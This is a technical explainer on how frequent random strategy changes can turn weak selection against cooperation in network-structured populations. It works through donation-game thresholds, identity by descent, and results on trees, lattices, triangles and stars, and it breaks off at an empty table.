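# How frequent random exploration can turn selection against cooperation in structured populations

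## Cooperation on networks, random strategy changes, and what "favoured by selection" means

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread when the success of each depends on what others are doing. Success means having offspring in genetic models and being imitated in cultural ones. Cooperation is a long-standing puzzle in the field because an individual who accepts help and gives none does better than the partner who gives it. Part of the answer is that organisms and people usually interact with neighbours rather than at random. They also tend to inherit or copy their behaviour from those same neighbours, so helpers can end up living among helpers.

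Many models of this process assume that copying is nearly always faithful. But genes mutate, and people make mistakes or try something new. Since about 2009, theorists have worked out what happens when such random changes are common. On some networks, enough of them turn selection against cooperation, even though the payoffs and links stay the same. Whether this happens depends on the game, how individuals update their strategies, and the technical definition of "favoured".

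### The games

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S and the defector gets the temptation T. The dilemma arises because T > R > P > S, so each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

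Most of the exact theory uses a special case, the donation game. A cooperator bears a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector does nothing. The payoffs are therefore R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors receive the benefit about as often as cooperators do but without bearing the cost, so selection works against cooperation.

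### One step of updating, under three rules

In a structured population, each individual interacts with, and copies or replaces, only certain others. Modellers usually represent this as a network in which each individual occupies a node and is linked to its neighbours. The number of neighbours is the individual's degree, k. Each individual plays the game with all its neighbours, and the payoffs affect its fitness, meaning its chance of reproducing or being imitated. A common formula is fitness = 1 + δ × payoff, where δ is the selection intensity. Under weak selection, δ is close to zero, which suits cases where the game is only one of many influences on success.

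A ring, where everyone has two neighbours, is enough to see how the update rules differ. Suppose a long stretch of cooperators borders a long stretch of defectors, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.1.

| Position on the ring | Payoff | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one place behind the border | 2b − 2c = 4 | 1.4 |
| Cooperator at the border | b − 2c = 1 | 1.1 |
| Defector at the border | b = 3 | 1.3 |
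| Defector one place behind the border | 0 | 1.0 |

Under **death-birth updating**, a random individual vacates its place and its neighbours compete to fill it, with chances proportional to their fitness. If the border defector leaves, the border cooperator (1.1) competes with the defector behind (1.0), so a cooperator takes the place with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52%. If the border cooperator leaves, the inner cooperator (1.4) competes with the border defector (1.3), and the defector wins only 48% of the time. The cooperators' stretch therefore tends to grow. For general b and c, the cooperator is more likely to win either contest when b is greater than 2c.

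Under **birth-death updating**, an individual reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The border now moves only if one of the two individuals beside it reproduces and the offspring replaces the other. The odds are 13 to 11 in the defector's favour. A larger benefit b does not help the cooperator, because the border defector earns 2c more whatever the value of b.

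Under **pairwise comparison (Fermi) updating**, a random individual looks at one random neighbour and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × difference)), where the difference is the neighbour's payoff minus its own and β is the selection intensity. In the example, the border defector earns 3 and the border cooperator earns 1. With β = 0.1, the defector copies the cooperator with probability 45% when it looks at it, while the cooperator copies the defector with probability 55%, so defection spreads under this rule too.

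The names are biological, but "vacating a place" can equally mean that a person reconsiders what to do and looks at their acquaintances.

### The rule b/c > k

The ring result, b/c > 2, is one case of a general rule. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that death-birth updating favours cooperation when b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours each individual has. This holds when selection is weak, random changes are very rare and the population is much larger than k. Copying among neighbours produces clusters of like strategies. By their approximation, a cooperator competing for a vacant place therefore has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than a competing defector has. That extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while helping its k neighbours subtracts ck, so the cooperator does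 better on average if b exceeds ck.

Ohtsuki and colleagues compared the rule with simulations of 100 and 500 individuals on rings, lattices and several kinds of random network. It agreed well with the simulations, but less closely where individuals had large and unequal numbers of neighbours. A finite population needs a somewhat higher benefit-to-cost ratio than the rule gives. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014), a review with new proofs, gives the threshold for N individuals as (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). This is about 4.3 when N = 100 and k = 4. If everyone has links to half the population, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

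Clustering gives no such help under birth-death or pairwise comparison updating. Allen and Nowak proved this for weak selection without mutation, on networks that look the same from every node. Cooperators still cluster under these two rules, but cooperation succeeds only if a typical cooperator earns more than its immediate neighbours, which are the individuals it helps. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator instead competes with the other neighbours of the vacant place, which are two links away and do not receive its help directly.

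### Random changes of strategy

Exploration means any change of strategy that does not depend on payoffs. Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012), in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs*, interpret the same mathematics as either genetic mutation or people trying out a strategy at random while they otherwise imitate their contacts. They note that mutation between cooperating and defecting types may be quite rare in genetic evolution, while exploration in cultural learning can be substantial. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* counts both learning errors and innovations as exploration.

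The literature has two easily confused conventions for the exploration rate. In work derived from population genetics, u is the probability that an update ignores the parent or role model and *redraws* the strategy, with cooperation and defection equally likely, so half of these draws leave the strategy unchanged. Other authors write μ for the probability that an individual *flips* to the opposite strategy. In *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos, 2025), for example, an individual flips with probability μ and otherwise goes through a pairwise comparison.

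Halving u does not convert it into μ. At u = 0.2, random draws change a strategy in 10% of updates and copying governs 80%, whereas at μ = 0.1, random flips also change a strategy in 10% of updates but copying governs 90%. The meaning of μ also varies between models. In *Social influence on complex networks*, copying disappears only as μ approaches 1. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) treats players who weigh their own alternatives instead of copying neighbours, and there payoffs lose all influence once μ reaches 1/2. Death-birth updating fills a place at every step, but under weak selection about half of all pairwise comparisons end with no copying, so the same nominal exploration rate makes up a larger share of actual events under pairwise comparison. A statement such as "cooperation loses at a rate of 0.2" is therefore hard to interpret without the update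 rule and the definition of the rate.

### Favoured, relative to what?

Without exploration, a finite population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors and stays that way. Theorists then compare two fixation probabilities, the chance that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors and the chance that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. With exploration, the population never settles, so the natural measure is the long-run average frequency of cooperators, ⟨x⟩.

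McAvoy and Wakeley (2020), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, call a trait favoured by selection if its average frequency is higher than it would be under neutrality, where payoffs have no effect on who reproduces. With two strategies and unbiased exploration, the neutral average is one half, so selection favours cooperation if the average frequency of cooperators, ⟨x⟩, is greater than 1/2. As exploration becomes very rare, this criterion agrees with the comparison of fixation probabilities. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses the same criterion for games that change over time.

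Whether selection favours cooperation in this sense depends on the baseline. Suppose people's random choices lean towards defection, so that 30% would cooperate if payoffs played no part. If 35% cooperate in the long run, selection favours cooperation, even though most people defect.

A reversal, then, is a change in the *sign* of selection's effect. On one network, with one game and one update rule, cooperation averages more than the baseline when exploration is rare and less than the baseline when it is frequent. This is easy to mistake for two other things, so here are some invented figures with a baseline of 50%:

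| | Rare exploration | Frequent exploration | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards one half | 60% | 52% | Cooperation throughout |
| Reversal | 52% | 49% | Cooperation, then defection |
| Collapse | 60% | 5% | Cooperation, then defection, by a wide margin |

Random strategy changes pull average cooperation towards one half in any model of this kind, because they do not depend on anyone's payoff. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* shows that, with symmetric mutation, average cooperation moves in a straight line from its mutation-free value to one half. If 70% cooperate without mutation, 66% do at μ = 0.1 and 54% at μ = 0.4. The average never crosses one half, and mutation does not change the payoff condition under which a player mostly cooperates. McAvoy and Wakeley call it trivial that selection has less effect as u approaches 1. They also find,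 less trivially, that the value of u before that limit can determine which trait selection favours.

In the reversal row, cooperation falls by only three percentage points, far less than in the row above, and nearly half the population still cooperates. Small changes like this are normal under weak selection, where ⟨x⟩ equals one half plus a term proportional to δ. That term can change sign while the average hardly moves.

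Frequent unbiased exploration also prevents cooperation from collapsing. Under death-birth updating with redraws, at least u/2 of all newcomers are cooperators whatever the payoffs, so at u = 0.5 average cooperation cannot be below 25%. Saying that selection favours defection is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that cooperation disappears.

### Which games change sides

A theorem by Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, makes it possible to tell which games a change in exploration will affect. Take any game between strategies A and B, where A earns a₁₁ against A and a₁₂ against B, and B earns a₂₁ against A and a₂₂ against B. Under weak selection, A is favoured over B when

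σa₁₁ + a₁₂ > a₂₁ + σa₂₂.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule and the exploration rate, but not on the payoffs. It weights encounters between individuals with the same strategy, so a σ above 1 means that these encounters are frequent enough to count more in selection than encounters between individuals with different strategies.

The theorem makes three assumptions. The update probabilities must respond smoothly to payoffs near zero selection intensity. The update rule must treat the two strategies alike apart from their payoffs. And in a game where the only payoff is a gain to A for meeting B, selection must not work against A, which fixes the direction of the inequality. The usual update rules meet these conditions. The main restriction is weak selection, since the theorem allows any exploration rate above zero.

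For the donation game, if σ > 1, the inequality holds when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c exceeds the threshold (b/c)* = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). Under death-birth updating on a large network where everyone has k neighbours, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) when exploration is rare, so the condition becomes b/c > k.

In prisoner's dilemma notation, selection favours cooperation when σ(R − P) > T − S. Under death-birth updating on regular networks, more frequent exploration lowers σ. This turns selection against cooperation only in games where the ratio (T − S)/(R − P) lies between the new σ and the old one. Selection still favours cooperation if the ratio is below the new σ, and it already opposed cooperation if the ratio is above the old σ.

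A ring of five individuals under death-birth updating shows how wide the band can be. With rare exploration, σ is 1.4, so selection favours cooperation only if b/c is above 6. Tarnita and colleagues simulated the same ring at u = 0.2 and estimated σ at 1.271, which puts the threshold near 8.4. An exact formula that Allen and colleagues published later gives a threshold of 7 for the same case. With either threshold, selection at b/c = 6.5 favours cooperation when exploration is rare and opposes it at u = 0.2. At both exploration rates, selection opposes cooperation when b/c = 3 and favours it when b/c = 10.

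In some populations the band has zero width. Tarnita and colleagues report that in a well-mixed population of N individuals σ is (N − 2)/N at every exploration rate, and that this holds at any selection intensity for a wide class of update rules, including pairwise comparison. Exploration therefore cannot change the direction of selection there. Under birth-death updating σ does vary with u, but Allen and colleagues proved that on the symmetric networks they studied selection never favours cooperation in the donation game at any mutation rate, so there is no selection for cooperation that exploration could reverse. The statement by Mittal and colleagues that selection can favour either behaviour "in any population structure", depending on the frequency of random changes, is too broad if taken literally, because a network in which everyone is linked to everyone is a counterexample. A reversal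 needs a structure and an update rule that support cooperation when exploration is rare, and a game close enough to the threshold that frequent exploration removes that support.

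## Exact results on regular networks under weak selection

Random changes of strategy break up the clusters that copying produces. Allen and colleagues calculated exactly how much clustering remains at a given exploration rate u, and how large the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must then be for selection to favour cooperation. Their results cover networks on which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, and every position looks like every other.

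Weak selection made it possible to split the problem in two. The first step was to measure the clustering in a population where payoffs have no influence. The second was to determine which way a very slight influence of payoffs would push that population.

### Tracing two neighbours back to a common source

Tracing the strategies of two neighbours back in time produces two random walks on the network. Whichever neighbour updated last took its strategy from one of its own neighbours, each equally likely, so its walk moves one link to that individual. Earlier updates along either walk move it another link in the same way. When both walks reach the same individual, the two strategies have a common source.

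At each step back along either walk, there is a probability u that the strategy came from exploration, a random draw, in which case nothing further back matters. The two neighbours are identical by descent if their walks meet before any random draw, and q is the probability of this. Walks that take T steps to meet do so without a random draw with probability (1 − u)^T, and q is the average of that quantity over all possible walks. At u = 0.1, the probability is 90% for walks that meet after one step but only 12% for walks that take 20.

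Two individuals who are identical by descent always have the same strategy. Otherwise, their strategies are independent, and each individual is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If two neighbours are identical by descent with probability q, then when one cooperates, the other also cooperates with probability (1 + q)/2. The correlation between their strategies is q.

The calculation is shortest on an infinite tree, a network where everyone has k neighbours and no path ever loops back. No real population looks like this, but large random networks in which everyone has k contacts come close, because short loops are rare in them. On a tree, the first step back avoids a random draw with probability 1 − u. With probability 1/k it lands on the other individual and the walks have met. Otherwise the walkers are now two links apart and must close those links one after the other, which they manage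 with probability q each time. Therefore

q = (1 − u) × [1 + (k − 1)q²] / k,

and solving this quadratic equation gives

q = [k − √(k² − 4(1 − u)²(k − 1))] / [2(1 − u)(k − 1)].

On an infinite tree where each node has four neighbours, q is 0.131 at u = 0.5, 0.277 at u = 0.1 and close to 1/3 when exploration is very rare. It does not approach 1 because two trails on an infinite tree may never meet. On a finite network or an infinite square lattice they always meet eventually, so q approaches 1 as exploration disappears.

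### Cost paid and benefit returned

According to *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016), for selection to favor cooperation under death-birth updating, a cooperator must on average receive a higher payoff than a random individual two steps away, because it competes with such individuals.

To turn this into a formula, let q(n) be the average probability of identity by descent between the two ends of a random walk of n steps. Some walks return to where they began, and those count as 1. For one step, q(1) is just q. Allen and Nowak proved that on symmetric networks, at any exploration rate, weak selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating when

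b × [q(1) − q(3)] > c × [1 − q(2)].

The right-hand side accounts for the cost of cooperation. A cooperator always bears this cost, while a competitor two steps away bears it less often because it shares the cooperator's strategy by descent only with probability q(2).

On the left-hand side, the difference q(1) − q(3) measures how much more help the cooperator receives than its competitor. The cooperator gets help from its neighbours, who are one step away, and the competitor gets help from its own neighbours, who are three steps from the cooperator.

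On a symmetric network, q(2) and q(3) both follow from q. Allen and colleagues used this to write the condition with q as the only measure of clustering:

b/c > k(1 − u)(1 − u − q) / [1 − u − q − qu(2 − u)(k − 1)].

On a tree, two individuals d links apart are identical by descent with probability q^d. The weight on the cost then works out as (k − 1)(1 − q²)/k, and the weight on the benefit as (k − 1)²q(1 − q²)/k². Most of this cancels when one divides them, leaving

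b/c > k / [(k − 1)q].

This generalises the rule b/c > k. That rule relies on a cooperator having one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has. With exploration, this advantage shrinks to (k − 1)q. For four neighbours, it falls to 0.83 at u = 0.1 and 0.39 at u = 0.5, while the cooperator still bears the full cost of helping all four.

These are the figures for the tree with k = 4:

| Exploration rate u | q | Weight on the cost, 1 − q(2) | Weight on the benefit, q(1) − q(3) | Threshold for b/c |
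|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.327 | 0.670 | 0.164 | 4.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.277 | 0.693 | 0.144 | 4.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.737 | 0.073 | 10.1 |

Nearly all of the change comes from a smaller benefit to cooperators. The random draws produce cooperators and defectors equally often, so they give defection no direct advantage. But they make a cooperator's neighbours less likely to be cooperators, so it receives less help while still bearing the cost of helping. As u approaches 1, the threshold grows roughly as k²/[(k − 1)(1 − u)], which is about 53 for k = 4 and u = 0.9.

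The same numbers determine what happens in other games. On the tree with k = 4, the structure coefficient σ falls from 1.67 when exploration is rare to 1.52 at u = 0.1 and 1.22 at u = 0.5. By u = 0.5, selection has turned against cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma where (T − S)/(R − P) lies between 1.22 and 1.67.

### The exploration rate at which selection turns

For a given game, one can turn the question round and ask how much exploration it takes to reverse selection. Write r for the game's benefit-to-cost ratio. On a tree, selection is neutral between the two strategies when q = k/[(k − 1)r]. Putting this value into the equation for q and solving for u gives the critical exploration rate,

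u* = (r − k)[(k − 1)r − k] / [(k − 1)r² + k²],

which applies when r is larger than k. The formula is a rearrangement of Allen and colleagues' condition and not one of their published results. With k = 4 and r = 5 it gives 11/91, or about 0.12. Selection favours cooperation below that rate and defection above it.

| Neighbours k | u* when b/c = 5 | u* when b/c = 10 | u* when b/c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
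| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 6 | selection never favours cooperation | 0.33 | 0.65 |

An infinite ring counts as a tree with k = 2. For b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs used earlier to illustrate the update rules on a ring, selection turns against cooperation at u = 1/13, or about 0.08.

When a game only just meets the rule b/c > k, it takes the least exploration to turn selection against cooperation. With four neighbours, each 0.1 by which b/c exceeds 4 raises the threshold u* by only about 0.0125. A large benefit raises u* much further, but on a tree u* is below 1 for every finite b/c, so frequent enough exploration can still turn selection against cooperation.

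*Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (2026) reports a similar effect without a network, in populations where cooperators discriminate between others by phenotype, meaning their observable traits. More frequent strategy mutation always raises the benefit-to-cost threshold, and for any fixed b/c, weak selection does not favour cooperation if strategy mutation is frequent enough. Phenotype mutation has a less simple effect, because when it is too rare, individuals differ too little for cooperators to discriminate between them.

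### How far the average moves

A critical rate of 0.12 may suggest that something dramatic happens there. It does not, at least under weak selection. The same quantities give the long-run average frequency of cooperators, ⟨x⟩, to a first approximation:

⟨x⟩ = ½ + δ × (1 − u)/(4u) × {b[q(1) − q(3)] − c[1 − q(2)]}.

This formula also follows from the derivation, though the paper does not print it. Payoffs here are averages over an individual's neighbours. The factor (1 − u)/u arises because selection acts through copying, while random draws keep pulling the frequency of cooperators back towards one half.

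For the tree with four neighbours, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, average cooperation is 50.4% at u = 0.05, 50.06% at u = 0.1, and 49.91% at both u = 0.2 and u = 0.5. In a population of a thousand, the reversed selection therefore leaves on average about one cooperator fewer than an even split. Stronger selection would make the difference larger, but the formula would no longer be reliable.

### Loops in the network

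The rule b/c > k depends on a network's shape only through the number of neighbours. Once exploration is frequent, that number is no longer enough. The thresholds below follow from Allen and colleagues' exact expressions for three infinite networks:

| Exploration rate u | Ring (k = 2) | Tree (k = 4) | Square lattice (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2.31 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
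| 0.1 | 3.19 | 4.82 | 5.59 |
| 0.5 | 7.46 | 10.1 | 12.8 |

Individuals have four neighbours on both the square lattice and the tree, but with any exploration the lattice needs a higher ratio. This is surprising at first, because neighbours are more alike on the lattice, where q is 0.346 at u = 0.1, compared with 0.277 on the tree.

This happens because the lattice's loops benefit a cooperator's competitors even more than the cooperator, and clustering helps cooperation only to the extent that it is greater around cooperators than around their competitors. Two individuals two links apart share one neighbour on a tree, whereas diagonal neighbours on a square lattice share two. More of the help from a cooperator's cluster therefore reaches its competitors, and at u = 0.1, q(3) is 0.236 on the lattice against 0.133 on the tree.

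A little exploration also raises the threshold more on some networks than on others. Allen and colleagues found that for low u the threshold on an infinite ring is about 2 + √(8u), which rises very steeply near u = 0. One random draw in a thousand updates lifts it from 2 to 2.09. On a tree where each node has k ≥ 3 neighbours, the threshold is about k + k²u/(k − 2), so the same amount of exploration lifts it only from 4 to 4.008 when k = 4. On the square lattice, the initial rise is steeper than on the tree but less steep than on the ring.

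In a finite population, "rare" exploration means that the population size N multiplied by u is much smaller than 1. With 400 individuals, u must be well below 1/400 for the results for vanishing exploration to apply strictly. Whether this condition is met has little effect on thresholds on a tree but a noticeable effect on those on a ring.

### The simulations

To check the theory, Allen and colleagues simulated death-birth updating on two kinds of network, each with 400 individuals. The first kind was a 20 × 20 square lattice whose opposite edges join, so that nobody sits at a border. The second kind was a random network where everyone has three neighbours. They set c = 1 and δ = 0.01, and varied b and the exploration rate.

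The simulations counted how often cooperators and defectors reproduced, because at δ = 0.01 average cooperation stays so close to one half that random variation easily hides the difference. In theory, cooperators do more than half of the reproducing exactly when they make up more than half of the population in the long run, and the count is less noisy. A combination of b and u was classed as favouring cooperation only if the data showed this with 98% confidence. Each combination took between 400 and 40,000 runs, with the most at high exploration rates.

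The results followed the predicted thresholds, which rise with u on both networks. At u = 0.1, for instance, the infinite-network formulas give thresholds of 5.6 for the lattice and 3.8 for the random networks. Some deviations were expected on the random networks because, unlike a tree, they contain a few short loops.

These tests are good evidence that the formulas for infinite networks also hold for populations of a few hundred. They are weaker evidence about very frequent exploration, since they concentrated on rates between about 0.001 and 0.1. They also used the weak selection that the theory assumes, so they could not show whether the formulas fail under stronger selection.

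### Triangles

In many social networks, two friends of the same person are also friends with each other. Such triangles prevent selection from favouring cooperation once the exploration rate passes some high threshold, however large the benefit.

Allen and colleagues' method covers the triangular lattice, where everyone has six neighbours and every link belongs to two triangles. When u is close to 1, almost no two individuals are identical by descent, so q(1) is close to zero. But q(3) does not vanish, because some three-step walks go round a triangle and end where they started, and an individual is always identical to itself. A three-step walk does this with probability 2/6 × 1/6 = 1/18. The weight on the benefit, q(1) − q(3), therefore approaches −1/18, so a larger b makes cooperation do worse.

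Once frequent exploration has broken up clusters of cooperators, a cooperator's neighbours hardly ever share its strategy by descent, so its help no longer comes back to it through them. The cooperator competes for vacant places with its neighbours' neighbours. In a network with triangles, some of these competitors are also its own neighbours, so it helps them directly. The remaining benefit therefore goes to its competitors.

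Allen and colleagues' condition for the infinite triangular lattice gives a b/c threshold that rises from 6 at very low exploration to about 16 at u = 0.2, compared with about 8 on a tree with six neighbours. The threshold grows without limit as u approaches roughly 0.5, and above that rate no value of b/c is enough for selection to favour cooperation.

Allen and colleagues summarise the effect of exploration as a threshold that increases with u on any fixed graph. This is true for trees, but on the triangular lattice it holds only until the threshold disappears. Allen and Nowak later described this more carefully, as a pattern found in each family of graphs examined.

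For other games, the triangular lattice at high exploration is less favourable to cooperation than a large well-mixed population. Its σ falls below 1, the well-mixed value, and approaches 0.875 as u approaches 1. Selection could therefore oppose cooperation in some games where it would favour cooperation without structure. The effect of selection is very small, however. At u = 0.9, with b = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, average cooperation on the triangular lattice is about 49.96%.

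The number of triangles matters as well as their presence. A random network of 400 individuals with three neighbours each contains only one or two triangles on average, so the weight on the benefit turns negative only when u is above about 0.99. In some networks without triangles, selection cannot favour cooperation at any exploration rate, however large the benefit, but for a different reason. If a population consists of two groups and everyone is linked to all members of the other group and none of their own, walks of one step and of three steps end in the same places with the same probabilities, so the cooperator and its competitor receive equal help. Allen, Lippner and colleagues found the same result without exploration.

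### Birth-death updating

The result that birth-death updating never favours cooperation, whatever the exploration rate, comes from comparing a cooperator with its immediate neighbours.

Allen and Nowak give the weight on the benefit as

q(1) − q(2) − u × [q(1) − q̄],

where q̄ is the average probability of identity by descent across the whole population. The first difference is negative, since q(2) = q/(1 − u) is always larger than q. A cooperator's neighbours have a cooperator next to them for certain, namely the cooperator itself, so on average they receive more help than it does.

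The last term appears only with exploration. Individuals who reproduce often also produce more offspring with randomly drawn strategies, so a strategy with a higher birth rate loses some of its advantage through mutation. This does not happen under death-birth updating, because everyone is equally likely to die and an individual's success does not affect how often random draws occur.

Allen and colleagues showed that the total weight on the benefit is negative at every exploration rate above zero. For example, it is about −0.06 on a very large tree-like network with four neighbours per node and u = 0.1. The cost term also works against cooperation. Increasing the benefit therefore cannot make selection favour cooperation under this rule, and it slightly strengthens selection against it.

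These proofs do not cover pairwise comparison with frequent exploration. Allen and Nowak say only that one could analyse other update rules with mutation in a similar way. Mittal and colleagues studied very frequent exploration with a different method.

### How weak, and how symmetric?

Allen and colleagues require δ to be much smaller than 1/m, where m is the number of individuals who affect a given individual's fitness. Under death-birth updating, m counts everyone within three links. On a square lattice, m is about 25, so 1/m is about 0.04, four times the value in the simulations with δ = 0.01. On a tree with ten neighbours, m is about 900, so the theory is formally guaranteed to hold only under extremely weak selection.

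The weak-selection condition may be stricter than necessary. In their work on arbitrary networks, Allen, Lippner and colleagues ran simulations without exploration in which cooperating reduced an individual's fitness by 2.5%, a reduction that experimenters have measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. On several irregular networks of 100 individuals, the weak-selection thresholds still predicted the outcome very accurately. This is encouraging for modest selection, but we can infer little from it about situations in which people respond strongly to payoffs.

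The symmetry requirement is also demanding. It must be possible to swap any two individuals without changing the pattern of links, and all the neighbours of any one individual must be equivalent. Having the same number of neighbours for everyone is not enough. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (McAvoy, 2026) gives the example of the Frucht graph, where everyone has three neighbours but no two positions are alike. Symmetry allows a shortcut for calculating when two walks meet, but the shortcut fails on this graph.

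Without exploration, *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) established the exact death-birth threshold for all networks in which everyone has k neighbours, symmetric or not. The threshold depends only on k and the population size.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues extended the condition with q(1), q(2) and q(3) to arbitrary networks with exploration. If everyone has k equally strong links, the condition still reduces to the formula with q alone, as long as q is the average over all pairs of neighbours. Symmetry makes q easy to find, but without it one has to solve a system of equations with one unknown for every pair of individuals, nearly 80,000 of them for a population of 400.

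Computation is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2012. McAvoy's algorithm finds the meeting times for all pairs in a random network of 1,000 individuals in about seven seconds on a laptop, and he applies it to average strategy frequencies as well as to fixation. Unequal numbers of neighbours are a more serious complication. McAvoy and Wakeley found that average frequencies on such networks can rise over one range of exploration rates and fall over another.

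## Exact results for unequal networks and for populations divided into groups

In many real networks, a few individuals have many neighbours and most have only a few. A strategy adopted by a well-connected individual can then spread further than one adopted at the edge. A cooperator with twenty neighbours may also give up more than a cooperator with one, or give less to each neighbour. Neither difference arises on a regular network. McAvoy and Wakeley developed a method that accounts for both on any fixed network and at any exploration rate above zero, as long as selection is weak.

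### The long-run average on any fixed network

The method starts by measuring how much each position matters to the population. We pick an individual at random and trace its strategy back, from each holder to the one it came from, until the line reaches a random draw. Let zᵢ be the probability that the line ends at position i. Dividing zᵢ by the chance that the individual at i dies in a given step gives the position's mutation-weighted reproductive value, πᵢ. Under death-birth updating, everyone is equally likely to die, so πᵢ is N × zᵢ.

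Identity by state is the probability that two individuals have the same strategy, whether through shared descent or by coincidence. It again equals (1 + q)/2, with a separate q for each pair. These probabilities determine an individual's expected payoff when another cooperates.

The last quantity needed is the marginal effect of success, m(k, j→i), which measures how much a small rise in k's success changes the probability that j's offspring replaces i, for any three positions i, j and k. Under death-birth updating, j's own success raises that probability and the success of i's other neighbours lowers it.

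Together, these quantities give the long-run average frequency of cooperators under weak selection:

⟨x⟩ = ½ + (δ/2u) × Σ πᵢ × m(k, j→i) × [(1 − u) × U(k | j) + u × U(k) − U(k | i)].

The sum runs over all positions i, j and k. U(k | j) is the average payoff to k when j cooperates, and U(k) is the average payoff to k overall, both calculated without selection. The bracket counts the cooperators gained and lost at position i when j's offspring replaces the individual there. The position gains a cooperator if j cooperates and transmits its strategy, or if a random draw produces a cooperator, and it loses one if the replaced individual was a cooperator.

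Under death-birth updating, the formula again compares a cooperator's payoff with that of a rival for the same vacant place. The result can vary from place to place, and the reproductive values determine how much weight each place gets.

When individuals have different numbers of neighbours, the average level of cooperation can be defined in more than one way. McAvoy and Wakeley weight every individual equally. Allen, Lippner and colleagues, in their extension to arbitrary exploration rates, weight individuals by their number of neighbours and say that selection favours cooperation if this weighted average exceeds one half. The two criteria give the same result when everyone has the same number of neighbours. Otherwise they can differ near the threshold, since cooperators may do well at the hubs and badly elsewhere.

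### A star with four leaves

A star consists of one hub linked to several leaves that have no other links. Under death-birth updating, a leaf always takes its strategy from the hub, and the hub takes its strategy from a random leaf. A line traced back from the hub therefore alternates between hub and leaf, and it ends at the hub with probability

u + u(1 − u)² + u(1 − u)⁴ + … = 1/(2 − u).

A line that starts from a leaf needs one faithful step to reach the hub, so it ends there with probability (1 − u)/(2 − u). Averaging over the hub and n leaves gives

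z(hub) = [1 + n(1 − u)] / [(n + 1)(2 − u)].

| Exploration rate u | z for the hub | z for each of four leaves |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.150 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.186 |

Multiplying by five gives the reproductive values. When exploration is rare, the hub's value is four times a leaf's. As u approaches 1, all positions approach the same value, because almost everyone chooses a strategy at random and nobody's position helps them spread theirs.

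The star also shows that a hub is not enough to support cooperation. Two different neighbours compete only when the hub's place is vacant, and both are leaves that received help from the same hub, so the benefit cancels and only the cost remains. With c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the average frequency of cooperators on this star is 49.70% when exploration is rare, 49.78% at u = 0.1 and 49.94% at u = 0.5, whatever the value of b. Selection opposes cooperation throughout, so there is no reversal.

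### Separate goods and divided goods

McAvoy and Wakeley used the method to compare two forms of cooperation. In one, a cooperator makes a separate good for each neighbour, each with benefit b to the neighbour and cost c to the cooperator. Grooming among primates is roughly like this, since an animal with more partners does more grooming. In the other, a cooperator bears the cost c once and divides a single benefit b among all its neighbours, as vampire bats do when they share food. The two are equivalent, up to a rescaling of payoffs, when everyone has the same number of neighbours. On an unequal network, payoffs from the divided good depend on who is giving to whom, and a single structure coefficient σ can no longer describe the outcome, although the formula above still applies.

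The exact results for unequal networks cover one Barabási–Albert network and one Erdős–Rényi network, each with 50 individuals and death-birth updating. In a Barabási–Albert network, new members are more likely to link to individuals who already have many links, which produces a few large hubs. An Erdős–Rényi network has links placed at random, so the number of neighbours varies less between individuals.

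On the Barabási–Albert network, selection favoured the divided good at low exploration rates even with b = 0.9 and c = 1, when the cost of the good exceeds its benefit. This is possible because a cooperating hub surrounded by cooperators receives benefits from many neighbours but bears the cost only once. It therefore wins most contests for the places around it and fills them with more cooperators. More exploration weakens this effect because the hub's offspring are more often defectors and a random draw more often places a defector in the hub. Cooperation's advantage shrank to zero as exploration increased and then became slightly negative.

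The Erdős–Rényi network did not support cooperation when b was below c. With b = 5 and c = 1, selection favoured both kinds of good when exploration was low. It favoured separate goods more strongly at the lowest exploration rates and divided goods more strongly at slightly higher ones. Simulations with δ = 0.05 agreed with the calculated curves, and simulations with stronger selection gave qualitatively similar results. But we cannot tell how common these patterns are from a single example of each type.

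McAvoy and Wakeley plot how the effect of selection varies with the exploration rate but do not state where it changes sign. A smaller network allows exact values. It consists of two stars with linked hubs, each with ten individuals (a hub and nine leaves). The thresholds below come from applying their formula to this network and are not among their published examples.

| Exploration rate u | Threshold for b/c, separate goods | Threshold for b/c, divided good |
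|---|---|---|
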